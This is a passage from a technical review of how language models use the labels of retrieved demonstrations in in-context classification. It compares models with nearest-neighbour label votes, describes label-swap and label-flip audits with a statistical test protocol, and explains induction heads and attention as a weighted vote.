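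Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of similar strategies. They point to Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that use different steps but always return the same list. By the same reasoning, a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove that a model copied its neighbours' labels, and showing that it did requires changing the labels.

### How close the vote comes

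The vote can still show whether the model was needed for the score. An early and blunt answer came from Bertini Baldassini and colleagues, who tested IDEFICS 9B, an open model that reads images and text together. They retrieved demonstrations with CLIP, an image and text encoder, and gave the model no instructions, so it had to infer the task from the demonstrations. Accuracy with 16 demonstrations, in percent, was:

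| Task | Model, random demonstrations | Model, retrieved demonstrations | Vote, retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 49.7 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 23.9 | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 52.0 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| Rendered SST-2 (review sentences as images) | 57.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Retrieval improved the model on all four tasks, by 51 points on ImageNet. But the vote did about as well as the model on two tasks and better on the other two. The study concluded that in-context learning with retrieved demonstrations was "useless" for classification. That was fair for this model on these tasks, though IDEFICS is now old and weak.

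The vote usually does worse than the model on open-ended answers, where the right output is often absent from the prompt. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the model scored 56.3 and the vote 43.1. The vote was also far worse at writing captions. The one exception was VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people, where the vote scored 43.6 and the model 34.2.

Mishra and colleagues put the comparison differently and asked how much of the gain from demonstrations the vote recovers. They first prompted the model with the written category definitions alone, then added retrieved demonstrations, and computed

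share recovered = (vote − definitions only) / (definitions with demonstrations − definitions only)

where each term is a weighted F1 score. On the party platforms, Mistral scored 0.404 with definitions alone and 0.551 with demonstrations added, while the vote scored 0.515. The vote therefore recovered 0.111 of a gain of 0.147, or 75%. On BFRS, a set of reports of political violence in Pakistan with 12 labels and 20 demonstrations per query, it recovered 93%. On development data, the separate set they used to choose k, the figures were 74% and 88%.

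The retrieved labels help to explain this. The most common label made up 52.5% of the demonstrations for party platforms and 75.9% for political violence. It made up 70.0% for the protest reports, but the vote there scored 0.649, slightly less than Mistral with the definitions alone. Mishra and colleagues leave that dataset out of the calculation because the gain from demonstrations was too small for a stable ratio.

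These high shares are for Mistral, a small model from 2023. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the shares calculated from the published test scores are only 35% on party platforms and 55% on political violence. The vote is the same in both calculations, but Llama scores higher with the definitions alone, and its final score is further above the vote's. The share recovered therefore depends on the model and prompt as much as on the data. It also compares only total scores, and the vote and the model may get different sentences right, so a share of 75% doesn't mean that copying produced 75% of the improvement.

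A larger pool contains closer rows, so Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the neighbours by retrieving eight rows each time from pools of 16, 32 and so on up to 512, and finally from the full training set. They compared the weighted vote with four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, averaging over 19 datasets. The vote's accuracy rose from 72.81% with the smallest pool to 85.50% with the full one. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, rose from 72.73% to 85.26%, and the vote had the highest average at every pool size.

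With the full pool, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.24 points below the vote, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% interval from 1.12 below to 0.53 above). The other three models scored significantly lower than the vote, by 1.9 to 3.5 points. On average, Gemma 3 27B corrected a wrong vote on 3.2% of rows and replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer on 3.4%. It left almost four fifths of the vote's errors uncorrected.

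Results on individual datasets differ widely from the averages, especially when the pool is small. With 16 candidates, the eight retrieved rows are half the pool, and many of them may have little in common with the query. On Dry Bean, which has seven varieties of bean, the vote scored 64.5% with 16 candidates and Qwen3 32B scored 76.0%. With the full pool, both scored about 92%. But on PC3, a software dataset, the vote scored 89.9% with 16 candidates and Qwen3 32B only 72.6%. The vote's score on PC3 barely changed with pool size, probably because one class is so common that a vote mostly returns it.

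Wang and colleagues checked whether the setup might have favoured the vote. They ran two of the models with 4 and 16 demonstrations as well as 8, rewrote the rows as sentences, and added classification rules learned from the training data. The vote stayed ahead in nearly every setting. However, its weights came from distances that the prompt did not include. Wang and colleagues also turned off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning and took each answer from the first token, which is not how people normally use current models. Tables of numbers probably also suit a distance calculation better than a language model, so the result may not hold for text.

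### Signs that a model does more than vote

Similar scores don't establish whether a model combines the labels as a vote would. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues ran several experiments that bear on this question, though they didn't design all of them to answer it.

A simple test is to change the order of the demonstrations, because a vote gives the same answer in any order unless ties are broken by order. The nearest demonstration normally came last in the IDEFICS prompt. Putting it first lowered accuracy on the review sentences of Rendered SST-2 with 16 demonstrations from 82.8% to 67.7%, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 75.7% to 73.8%. The model was therefore not taking a plain vote on the review sentences.

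The model sometimes copied a single demonstration. In question answering with retrieved demonstrations, its output exactly matched the last demonstration's answer about 12% of the time, excluding yes/no answers. For captions, the rate was 24% with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. Exact copies were extremely rare with random demonstrations. With the order reversed, the model copied the last demonstration less often but still favored later ones, so both recency and similarity affected its output.

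Another experiment removed the images from the demonstrations and kept the labels. With retrieved demonstrations, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 75.7% to 69.7%. The model still received the query image, but the demonstrations were now little more than a list of class names. Most of the benefit of retrieval evidently came from these labels.

If retrieval helps because one label dominates the demonstrations, using equal numbers of each label should remove the benefit. The researchers tested this on their two binary tasks by taking the same number of nearest demonstrations from each class. Averaged over both tasks and four prompt lengths, ordinary retrieval beat random selection by 16.9 points, and balanced retrieval beat it by 10.0. The model therefore kept more than half the gain even though an unweighted vote would have been tied on every query. This doesn't show that the model had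 stopped using the labels, because a weighted vote can still favour one label when the numbers are equal, and a model can still copy the label of the last demonstration. Balancing also replaces some near neighbours with more distant ones, which alone could account for part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on tables, choosing eight rows with balanced labels from the 32 nearest. Accuracy fell on all 19 datasets, by an average of 7.5 points for Gemma 3 12B and 10.6 for Qwen3 8B.

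Bertini Baldassini and colleagues also built an "oracle" retriever, which uses the correct answer to fetch demonstrations with similar answers. If the correct answer is "yes", all the demonstrations have the answer "yes", whatever their pictures show. This greatly improved captioning and question answering. No real system could use this method, since it requires knowing the answer in advance, but the result shows that IDEFICS could benefit from suitable answers in the prompt even when the rest of the demonstration was barely related to the query.

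### When the model adds something

The studies on text and tables agree that a model is most useful where the neighbours' labels conflict. Mishra and colleagues compared accuracy on queries whose demonstrations all had the same label with accuracy on the quarter of queries where the two leading labels had the most nearly equal support. Accuracy on development data, in percent, was:

| Dataset | Labels | Vote | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
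|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | unanimous | 93.8 | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| Party platforms | nearly tied | 28.9 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| Protest reports | unanimous | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Protest reports | nearly tied | 52.4 | 66.7 | 59.5 |
| Political violence | unanimous | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Political violence | nearly tied | 49.3 | 58.4 | 63.4 |

When the labels were unanimous, neither model beat the vote, and Mistral lost more than ten points on party platforms by departing from it. Both models beat the vote on all three datasets when the labels were nearly tied. Some of this advantage is expected, since a nearly tied vote is close to a guess and any further information will help. Mishra and colleagues did not run significance tests on these subsets.

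On tables, the models beat the vote over a narrower range of label splits. When no label appeared more than four times among the eight demonstrations, three of the four models beat the vote, with Gemma 3 27B ahead by 3.6 points. When five to seven demonstrations shared a label, the vote beat every model. At five of eight, Qwen3 8B was 9.9 points behind the vote, so it often predicted a different label when the small majority was right.

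The models' accuracy relative to the vote also depended on how close the neighbours were. Among the split cases, Gemma 3 27B scored 8.1 points above the vote for the fifth of queries with the closest neighbours. For the fifth with the most distant neighbours, all four models scored below the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 points. A model may need neighbours close enough to show why their labels differ, although the pattern across the middle three fifths was irregular.

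Macro-F1 gives every category the same weight, so rare categories count for more than they do in weighted F1. On test data for political violence, Llama's lead over the vote was 0.046 in weighted F1 and 0.088 in macro-F1. On the protest reports, Llama trailed slightly in weighted F1 but led by 0.030 in macro-F1. The vote is unlikely to predict a rare label correctly when retrieval seldom finds it. Only 12% of the development reports labelled "demonstration" had that label among their ten neighbours. On party platforms, however, neither model's lead was larger in macro-F1.

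A model can also use knowledge that the neighbours don't supply. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, Narnoli and Surdeanu's vote scored 0.72 with ten neighbours and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92. The reported match rates imply that the model repeated only about one in seven of the vote's errors. Even when all ten labels agreed, it gave a different answer for 12.5% of sentences. GPT-4o-mini can presumably recognise praise without examples. But the gap is also large because the vote was weak. Chen, Zhang and Chen's vote among eight neighbours reached 87.3% on the same task with a different encoder, so an auditor should try a better encoder before attributing the whole gap to the model.

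A model's prior knowledge doesn't always help. On Implicit Prompts, Qwen-7B scored 0.50 and the vote scored 0.78. When all ten labels were the same, Qwen-7B gave that label only 36% of the time.

Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that, as a general rule, a model behaves like a vote when the demonstrations are relevant to the query and relies on what it learned in training when they aren't. They had a person judge the relevance of the demonstrations for 50 queries per dataset. With 20 demonstrations, average relevance accounted for 63% of the variation in kappa between GPT-4o-mini and the vote. But that figure comes from six datasets, which also differ in many other ways. When they used Qwen-7B's own relevance ratings instead, the correlation with its kappa was about zero. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

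They suggest that a vote can replace the model where relevant examples are available. The evidence better supports choosing between them for each query. A system could accept the vote when the labels are unanimous and call the model when they are divided, which would save most of the computation on datasets with high agreement. The level of agreement required needs testing on held-out data, since on tables the vote was more accurate than the models even when the majority was small. On the protest reports, even a unanimous vote was wrong about one time in five, and neither Mistral nor Llama did any better on those queries.

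## Changing the labels to see whether the model follows them

A model can agree with a vote over the demonstration labels on nearly every query even if it never uses those labels, because the query's wording affects both. The wording determines which neighbours the retriever finds, and it also influences the model's answer directly. Changing the labels while keeping the query fixed separates these two effects.

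### The label-following rate

For each query q, the experimenter writes new labels y′₁, …, y′_k into the prompt and decides in advance which label t(q) they point to. This might be the new label of the nearest demonstration, or the new majority label. The label-following rate is the share of the n queries whose prediction equals that label:

F = (1/n) · Σ_q 1[f(x_q; x₁, …, x_k; y′₁, …, y′_k) = t(q)]

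Some predictions would equal t(q) even if the labels were unchanged, so F needs a baseline, F₀, the same share under the original labels. Suppose a test swaps "positive" and "negative" in the demonstrations for 400 hotel reviews. Under the original labels, 48 predictions equal the new majority label, so F₀ is 12%. After the swap, 80 do, so F is 20%. The effect of the labels is F − F₀, or 8 percentage points.

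### Shuffled and random labels

The mildest changes alter only the labels attached to the demonstrations, leaving the query, the instructions, and the demonstration texts and their order as they were. Shuffling permutes the labels already in the prompt, while randomising draws a new label for each text. These tests differ greatly when the demonstrations are retrieved. If seven of eight labels are "positive", shuffling at most moves the one "negative" to another demonstration, and if all eight agree it changes nothing. An unweighted vote gives the same answer after any shuffle (ties aside), so shuffling won't detect a model that merely counts labels. Randomising between two equally likely labels makes about half of them wrong and reduces the vote's accuracy to chance.

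A large drop in accuracy after randomising therefore shows that the predictions depended on the labels, but not that the model followed any particular label, since contradictory labels on similar texts might make its answers erratic. The label-following rate for the nearest demonstration helps to distinguish between these two explanations.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* found the small effect of random labels mentioned earlier using prompts with 16 randomly drawn demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all of the 12 set-ups (six language models, each with two ways of scoring the answers), and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Even with every label wrong, most of the benefit of demonstrations usually remained, although GPT-J (6 billion parameters) lost nearly 10 points on classification.

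Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-J on three sets of customer reviews. Gold and random labels again gave similar accuracy when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but random labels gave much lower accuracy than gold ones when the demonstrations were those nearest the query. The earlier finding therefore holds for random demonstrations but not for top-k retrieval, where each label is paired with a text much like the query.

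Close texts with random labels can even be worse than no demonstrations. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues took texts from a large unlabelled corpus and labelled each at random. On CR, a set of product reviews, GPT-J scored 73.2% with no demonstrations, 77.8% with randomly chosen texts and 62.1% with the nearest texts. But the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with the same scoring method, averaged 50.5% with randomly chosen texts and 55.1% with the nearest ones over six datasets. Closer texts can evidently help more than their random labels hurt.

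Shuffling is a stronger test when a task has many labels, because the neighbours then tend to have several different ones. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, tried it on HWU64, a set of requests to a digital assistant with 64 intents, and on GoEmotions, a set of short comments labelled by emotion. On HWU64, shuffling lowered accuracy more than any other change they made. The loss grew with the number of demonstrations and was greater for the larger model, though accuracy stayed well above chance. Milios and colleagues suggest that larger models try to learn the altered mapping, but a random shuffle leaves no consistent mapping to learn. A model that copied the label of the closest demonstration would show the same losses, because shuffling often makes that label wrong.

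They also ran the reverse test, which kept the labels and replaced each text with another from the same class. This change would not affect an unweighted vote over the labels. On HWU64, accuracy fell for both models, so the models were doing more than counting labels. On GoEmotions, accuracy hardly changed.

### Flipping the nearest label

This test changes only the label of the top-ranked demonstration. If seven of eight demonstrations are "positive", flipping one of those seven cannot change the majority, so a prediction that moves to the new label must have depended heavily on that one demonstration.

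Changing one demonstration's label can also change the majority label, so the majority needs checking. Lyu and colleagues illustrate copying with the review "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price." One of its three demonstrations is another complaint that a player isn't worth its price. When that demonstration's label changes from "great" to "terrible", the prediction changes too. But the change also leaves two "terrible" labels and one "great" instead of two "great" and one "terrible", so a model that predicted the most common label would give the same two answers.

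A model may also follow the nearest demonstration's label because of its position. Many systems put that demonstration last, and models may favour the last label regardless of the text it belongs to. Randomising the order and flipping the farthest demonstration's label as a control separates the effect of similarity rank from that of position. The test is most informative on queries with an obvious answer, because on borderline queries it can be reasonable to follow the label of a near-identical text.

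In the extreme version of this test, Lyu and colleagues put a copy of the test review in the prompt, with either the right or the wrong label. On CR, GPT-J's prediction matched the copy's label 90.8% of the time when the label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. CR has only two labels, so the predictions that didn't match the wrong label were correct, and changing that one label lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 26.1%. If the model had ignored the label, its predictions would have been the same in both cases and the two match rates would have added up to 100%, but they add up to 164.7%. GPT-NeoX followed the label even more often, matching it 94.2% of the time when it was right and 81.7% when it was wrong, so its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 18.3%.

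These figures may overstate how often a model would copy in ordinary use. Lyu and colleagues used "channel" scoring, which picks the label that makes the query's text most probable, instead of the label that is most probable given the text. The prompt already contained that exact text after one of the labels, and language models readily repeat a sequence they have just seen.

### Swapping every label

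This test uses the full label swap from the hotel example and keeps the query, the texts and their order fixed. If the predictions change, they depend on the labels, but the model may have learned the labels' new meanings instead of copying the labels of neighbouring examples.

The mismatch set can separate the two. The table shows what three idealised models would predict for a positive review before and after the swap:

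| Model | Neighbours are positive reviews | Neighbours are negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the neighbours' labels | positive → negative | negative → positive |
| Learns what the labels now mean | positive → negative | positive → negative |
| Ignores the labels | positive → positive | positive → positive |

Copying and learning give the same answer when the neighbours share the query's class and opposite answers when they don't, both before and after the swap. The test works best if the prompt contains at least one demonstration from each class, because a model given only negative reviews has little basis for inferring the new name for positive ones.

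The most detailed evidence on swaps with retrieved demonstrations comes from the audit by Mishra and colleagues. Besides protest and rally in the protest reports, they exchanged welfare and environmental protection in the party platforms, and assassination and terrorism in the reports of political violence. Their switch rate, the percentage of predictions with either label that moved to the other, is a label-following rate for a subset of queries. On test data it was:

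| Dataset | Mistral 7B, demonstrations only | Mistral 7B, with definitions | Llama 70B, demonstrations only | Llama 70B, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | 45 | 26 | 71 | 9 |
| Protest reports | 64 | 44 | 69 | 20 |
| Political violence | 70 | 65 | 89 | 79 |

The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the switches. With demonstrations alone, Llama, the larger model, followed the swapped labels more than Mistral did. With written definitions, it followed them less than Mistral on two datasets, but on political violence it still switched 79% of the time, and its weighted F1 fell by 0.376. The definitions may not be the only reason for the lower rates, because the prompts without them also lacked a list of permitted labels. Some queries may have had few demonstrations with either label, so a rate of 45% doesn't mean that the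 model disregarded the new labels on the other 55%.

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether the models follow the definitions or the demonstrations when the two conflict. In one prompt they swapped the two definitions but left the demonstration labels alone, and in another they swapped the labels too, so the prompts differ only in the demonstration labels. Scored against the swapped definitions, Mistral's weighted F1 on protest reports rose from 0.221 to 0.567 when the demonstrations matched, and Llama's on political violence rose from 0.392 to 0.793. The smallest gain in the six comparisons was 0.114. In a more extreme test, they gave every category another category's definition. Mistral scored 0.021 to 0.025 with the old demonstration labels and 0.485 to 0.704 with matching ones. A researcher who revises a codebook but keeps the old labels in the demonstration pool should therefore expect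 to get mostly the old categories.

Some of this resistance to new definitions comes from the label names, which suggest their usual meaning. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the names with neutral identifiers but left the definitions and demonstrations in conflict, Mistral's score on protest reports rose from 0.221 to 0.480. On political violence it rose only from 0.370 to 0.400.

The label swaps don't show whether the models copied labels from the demonstrations or learned the mapping from them. Mishra and colleagues say their tests identify which mapping the predictions match, but not the internal cause. They also don't report switch rates separately for the mismatch set, where copying and learning would produce different answers.

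### Arbitrary tokens and the copy rate

Replacing each label with a meaningless token, such as "Class 1" or "blorp", keeps every text paired with its class but stops the model from using what the label names mean. Accuracy above chance must then come from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are retrieved, it can still come from copying, because a vote over their labels is equally accurate with tokens or names. Comparing the model with this vote is therefore more useful than comparing it with chance. If the model still beats the vote, it has probably inferred something from the texts. If it beat the vote with the real names but only matches it with tokens, its advantage probably came from the names' meanings, though unfamiliar tokens may also make the task harder.

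Milios and colleagues found that numbered class names lowered accuracy for every model on HWU64. The models still improved with more demonstrations, at about the same rate as with the original names. Replacing the names was particularly harmful on GoEmotions.

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested 11 open vision-language models with true class names, shuffled labels and arbitrary words. The demonstrations were random draws balanced across four classes rather than nearest neighbours. Rostami also recorded a copy rate, the share of predictions that matched the label of the most recent demonstration.

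On small photographs in four categories, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 94% with no demonstrations and 43% with one correctly labelled demonstration. Its copy rate with that demonstration was 83%, which accounts for nearly the whole fall. If the demonstration shares the query's class one time in four, copied answers can be right for at most 25% of queries. The other 17% of predictions can add at most 17 points, so the ceiling is 42%, close to the observed 43%. With more demonstrations, the copy rate dropped to about 35–42%, but accuracy stayed below 94%.

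Shuffling the labels hardly affected this model's accuracy, which Rostami takes as a sign that the model ignores the content of the demonstrations. Its answers could still have depended on the labels. When demonstrations are random, the last label is unrelated to the query both before and after a shuffle, so a model that always copied that label would score the same either way, even though many of its answers would change. Auditors should therefore compare predictions query by query as well as overall accuracy.

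With arbitrary words as labels, the 2-billion-parameter model stayed near the chance level of 25%, while the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 32% with no demonstrations to 80% with 16. The classes were balanced, so picking the most common label among the demonstrations would only give chance accuracy. The larger model must therefore have matched the query's image to the right demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger commercial model from 2025, also learned the arbitrary words, even though its accuracy fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations that used the true names. The three other commercial models in the test learned the arbitrary words too. They scored between 50% and 89% with eight demonstrations.

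Each condition had only about 25 to 40 queries, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 15 to 20 points either way. This could explain small differences, but not the large falls. The copy rate also needs adapting for retrieval, because if the nearest demonstration comes last, copying the last label and copying the nearest label look the same. An auditor should therefore randomise the order of the demonstrations and record both rates.

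### Demonstrations from only one side

The remaining procedure uses the query's gold label to choose the demonstrations. Long and colleagues take all the demonstrations from the query's own class in their "Homo" conditions and from other classes in their "Hetero" conditions. Each condition has a random and a nearest-neighbour version. The query, the instructions and the number of demonstrations stay fixed, but the demonstration texts change along with their labels, so this test is less controlled than the others.

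Long and colleagues tested four chat or instruction-tuned models with five demonstrations on nine datasets. They first divided the benefit of demonstrations into three parts. An answer is usable if it contains a permitted label in a form that the scoring script recognises. It is out of format if it means a permitted label but uses unexpected wording, and out of space if it isn't a permitted label at all, such as "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" are allowed. Comparing each zero-shot answer with the answer after adding demonstrations gives:

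label space = (correct answers gained from out-of-space − correct answers lost to out-of-space) / N

label format = (correct answers gained from out-of-format − correct answers lost to out-of-format) / N

discrimination = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / N, among answers usable both times

With random demonstrations, the average gain, depending on the model, was 6.3 to 10.8 points from label space, 1.6 to 5.5 from format, and −1.8 to 0.9 from discrimination. The demonstrations mainly showed the models which words to answer with, and wrong labels can do that too. Making every label wrong reduced the total gain by only 1.2 to 5.0 points, which helps explain why random labels had so little effect in earlier work. Much of the gain also depends on the zero-shot prompt being sparse. When the instruction listed the permitted labels, ChatGPT scored 73.6% without demonstrations and 73.4% with random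 ones.

Retrieving the nearest demonstrations raised discrimination above its level with random ones for all four models, to between 0.6 and 4.2 points. The Homo and Hetero conditions test whether this came from following labels. Adding the published average gains to each model's zero-shot accuracy gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | Zero-shot | Nearest, any class | Nearest, gold class only | Nearest, other classes only |
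|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 79.4 | 83.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (seven datasets) | 57.1 | 75.4 | 84.2 | 41.8 |
| A pure vote | – | – | 100 | 0 |

All four models are far from the pure vote. Mistral and Llama 2 are closer, and both gained when every demonstration had the test example's correct label. The two OpenAI models lost 4.5 and 6.4 points in the same condition, even though copying any label in the prompt would have given the right answer.

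When every demonstration had the same label, the prompt no longer showed the alternatives, and the models gave fewer usable answers. Demonstrations from any class raised ChatGPT's share of usable answers by 19.1 points, while demonstrations from the gold class alone raised it by 17.3. ChatGPT's discrimination improved slightly, from 4.2 to 4.9 points, so the loss came from the form of its answers. GPT-3.5 Instruct lost discrimination as well as usable answers. Long and colleagues conclude that selecting demonstrations involves a trade-off between similarity and label variety.

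The low scores when all demonstrations come from other classes are harder to interpret, because the gold label never appears in the prompt, which may not make clear that it is a valid answer. Random demonstrations from other classes have the same problem, so they are a fair control. Replacing them with the nearest demonstrations from other classes lowered accuracy by a further 5.4 to 9.1 points. This drop is better evidence that models follow the labels of similar texts, though the closer texts might also be more misleading regardless of their labels.

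Even one model, ChatGPT, failed in different ways on two datasets, and accuracy alone wouldn't have shown the difference. When the demonstrations were the nearest examples from the opposite class, its accuracy on SST-2 film reviews was 29.8 points below zero-shot. Discrimination rose by 0.5 points, but usable answers fell by 31.4. ChatGPT seldom gave the demonstrations' wrong label and instead gave answers that the script couldn't use. On AG News, usable answers rose by 22.9 points but discrimination fell by 31.4, as would happen if the model followed the wrong labels.

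### A minimal test protocol

An auditor can run a basic version of these tests with a few thousand model calls:

1. Retrieve the demonstrations once, remove copies of the queries, and save the texts and their order. List the permitted labels in every prompt and always take the most probable answer.
2. Draw 400 queries at random. Add further queries from the mismatch set until it contains 200, and use only the original 400 for overall rates.
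3. Run the original prompts twice, to see how often predictions change with no intervention.
4. Run four altered versions: the nearest label flipped, the farthest label flipped, all labels swapped, and all labels replaced with arbitrary tokens. With more than two classes, use one fixed reassignment for the swap.
5. For the three versions that change labels to other permitted labels, compute F and F₀, separately for the mismatch set and the other queries. For the tokens, compare accuracy with the vote. Count unusable answers separately throughout.

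The extra mismatch queries are needed because a random sample may contain too few. If 10% of queries are mismatches, a random 400 would include only about 40, and a rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. With 200 mismatch queries, the uncertainty falls to about 7 points. Finding that many requires searching about 2,000 labelled queries, but the search uses only the retriever and the gold labels.

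The comparison between F and F₀ should be paired, like the one between the model and the vote. Let b be the share of queries whose prediction moves to t(q) after the change, and c the share whose prediction moves away from it. Then

F − F₀ = b − c, with standard error √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

In the earlier example of 400 hotel reviews, suppose 40 predictions moved to the new majority label and 8 moved away from it. The effect is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 11.3. Treating the two runs as independent samples would widen the interval to 3.0 to 13.0. Resampling the queries, as Mishra and colleagues did 2,000 times for each comparison, can also produce a paired interval without the formula, as long as each resample uses the same queries for both conditions.

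If swapping the labels has a large effect on queries whose neighbours share their class, the model depends on the labels, and the mismatch set helps to show how it uses them. If predictions on that set match the neighbours' labels both before and after the swap, the model is copying. If they are mostly right before the swap and change to the exchanged label after it, the model has learned the new mapping. If flipping the nearest neighbour's label has much more effect than flipping the farthest one's, the model is giving more weight to similar examples, unlike an unweighted vote.

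## Why models follow the labels of similar examples

Changing the labels shows that many models depend on the labels of demonstrations similar to the query, but it doesn't show how. Attention, the operation that moves information between the tokens of a prompt, explains much of this dependence.

A language model keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. At the last token, where the answer comes next, a head computes a vector q. For each token i in the prompt so far it also computes a key kᵢ, which it compares with q, and a value vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head's output is

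Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The formula for aᵢ is the softmax function, which turns the scores q·kᵢ into positive weights that sum to 1, so the tokens whose keys best match q contribute most of the output. Researchers call q the "query vector", but it is different from the query that the model must label.

### Induction heads

Some attention heads continue repeated sequences. Suppose a prompt contains the name "Ada Quill" and later the word "Ada" again. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the vector of the next one, so the vector at "Quill" records that "Ada" came before it. In a later layer, a head at the second "Ada" gives most of its attention weight to "Quill", because the vector there records a preceding "Ada", and this makes "Quill" more likely to come next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains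 that this takes two layers because "Quill" and the second "Ada" have no information in common at first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the later head an induction head and writes its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the heads are easy to find. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) repeats a random sequence and measures, as each token reappears, how much attention each head gives to the token that followed it the first time.

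Demonstrations seldom repeat the query word for word. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version of the rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which A\* only resembles A. If A\* is a review similar to the query and B\* is its label, the rule copies that label. They suggested that such circuits carry out most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence is strongest for small models, where disabling induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, it is mainly correlational. They also measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, not as accuracy with labelled demonstrations.

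Models can also copy meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that copy whole words, separate from those that copy single tokens. The whole-word heads support tasks such as word-level translation. When the researchers disabled the single-token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

### Attention as a weighted vote

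Suppose the value vᵢ at each demonstration's label is a list with a 1 for that label and a 0 for every other. The head's output for each label is then the total weight of the demonstrations with that label, which is a weighted neighbour vote. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same calculation for Nadaraya–Watson estimation, a statistical method from 1964 that averages known outcomes, weighting similar cases more heavily.

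Take three hotel reviews as demonstrations. The nearest is "positive" and has a score of 2.0, and the other two are "negative", with scores of 1.0 and 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which sum to 11.76, so the weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. "Positive" wins by 0.63 to 0.37, although an unweighted vote would return "negative". Multiplying all three scores by a constant changes how much the nearest review counts:

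| Scores multiplied by | Nearest (positive) | Second (negative) | Third (negative) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 | negative, 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | positive, 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | positive, 0.94 |

The same formula can therefore behave like a majority vote when the scores are close together and like copying the nearest example's label when they are far apart. Training affects both how far apart the scores are and which texts count as similar. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention learns its measure of similarity from the outcomes, whereas the Nadaraya–Watson method uses only the distance between inputs. The model may therefore give the most weight to a different demonstration from the one the retriever ranked first.

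Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked for such a vote in GPT-J on the film-review sentences of SST-2. They averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by each head's attention to the demonstrations. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, the result matched the model's own prediction up to 89.2% of the time and the gold label up to 86.4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are the best of GPT-J's 448 heads. Also, GPT-J's own accuracy is 89.6%, so a predictor with 86.4% accuracy would agree with it about 79% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

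Han and colleagues also connect the vote to a Bayesian account of in-context learning. In that account, the model uses the demonstrations C to infer which task θ it is facing, and then averages over the possible tasks:

P(y | C, x_q) = Σ_θ P(y | x_q, θ) · P(θ | C, x_q)

They prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, this prediction approaches a similarity-weighted average of the demonstrations' labels, up to a gap that depends on how much the task's text differs from the training text. The proof assumes that text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes, and that the demonstrations are drawn independently from the task. Top-k retrieval breaks the second assumption because it picks demonstrations for their similarity to the query. Eight demonstrations may also be too few for the result to apply.

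### Heads that compare texts and pass on labels

If attention works as a vote, disabling the heads that promote one label should shift predictions to the other. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, tested this on Llama-7B and GPT-J with five sentence datasets. They replaced the class names with "foo" and "bar" and gave each query two randomly chosen demonstrations per class. In each model they identified twelve heads (about 1% of the total in Llama), six promoting "foo" and six promoting "bar".

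Disabling the six heads that promoted the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models mostly gave the other label. Disabling the six heads that promoted the wrong label raised accuracy to over 99%.

Yu and Ananiadou describe these heads as a form of metric learning, which means learning a measure of similarity:

1. Early layers gather information about each demonstration's text at the position of its label, and information about the query at the last position.
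2. In a later head, the key at each label reflects the text before it, and q reflects the query. Their product measures how similar the two texts are.
3. The value at each label carries the label itself, so the labels of similar texts reach the output with more weight.

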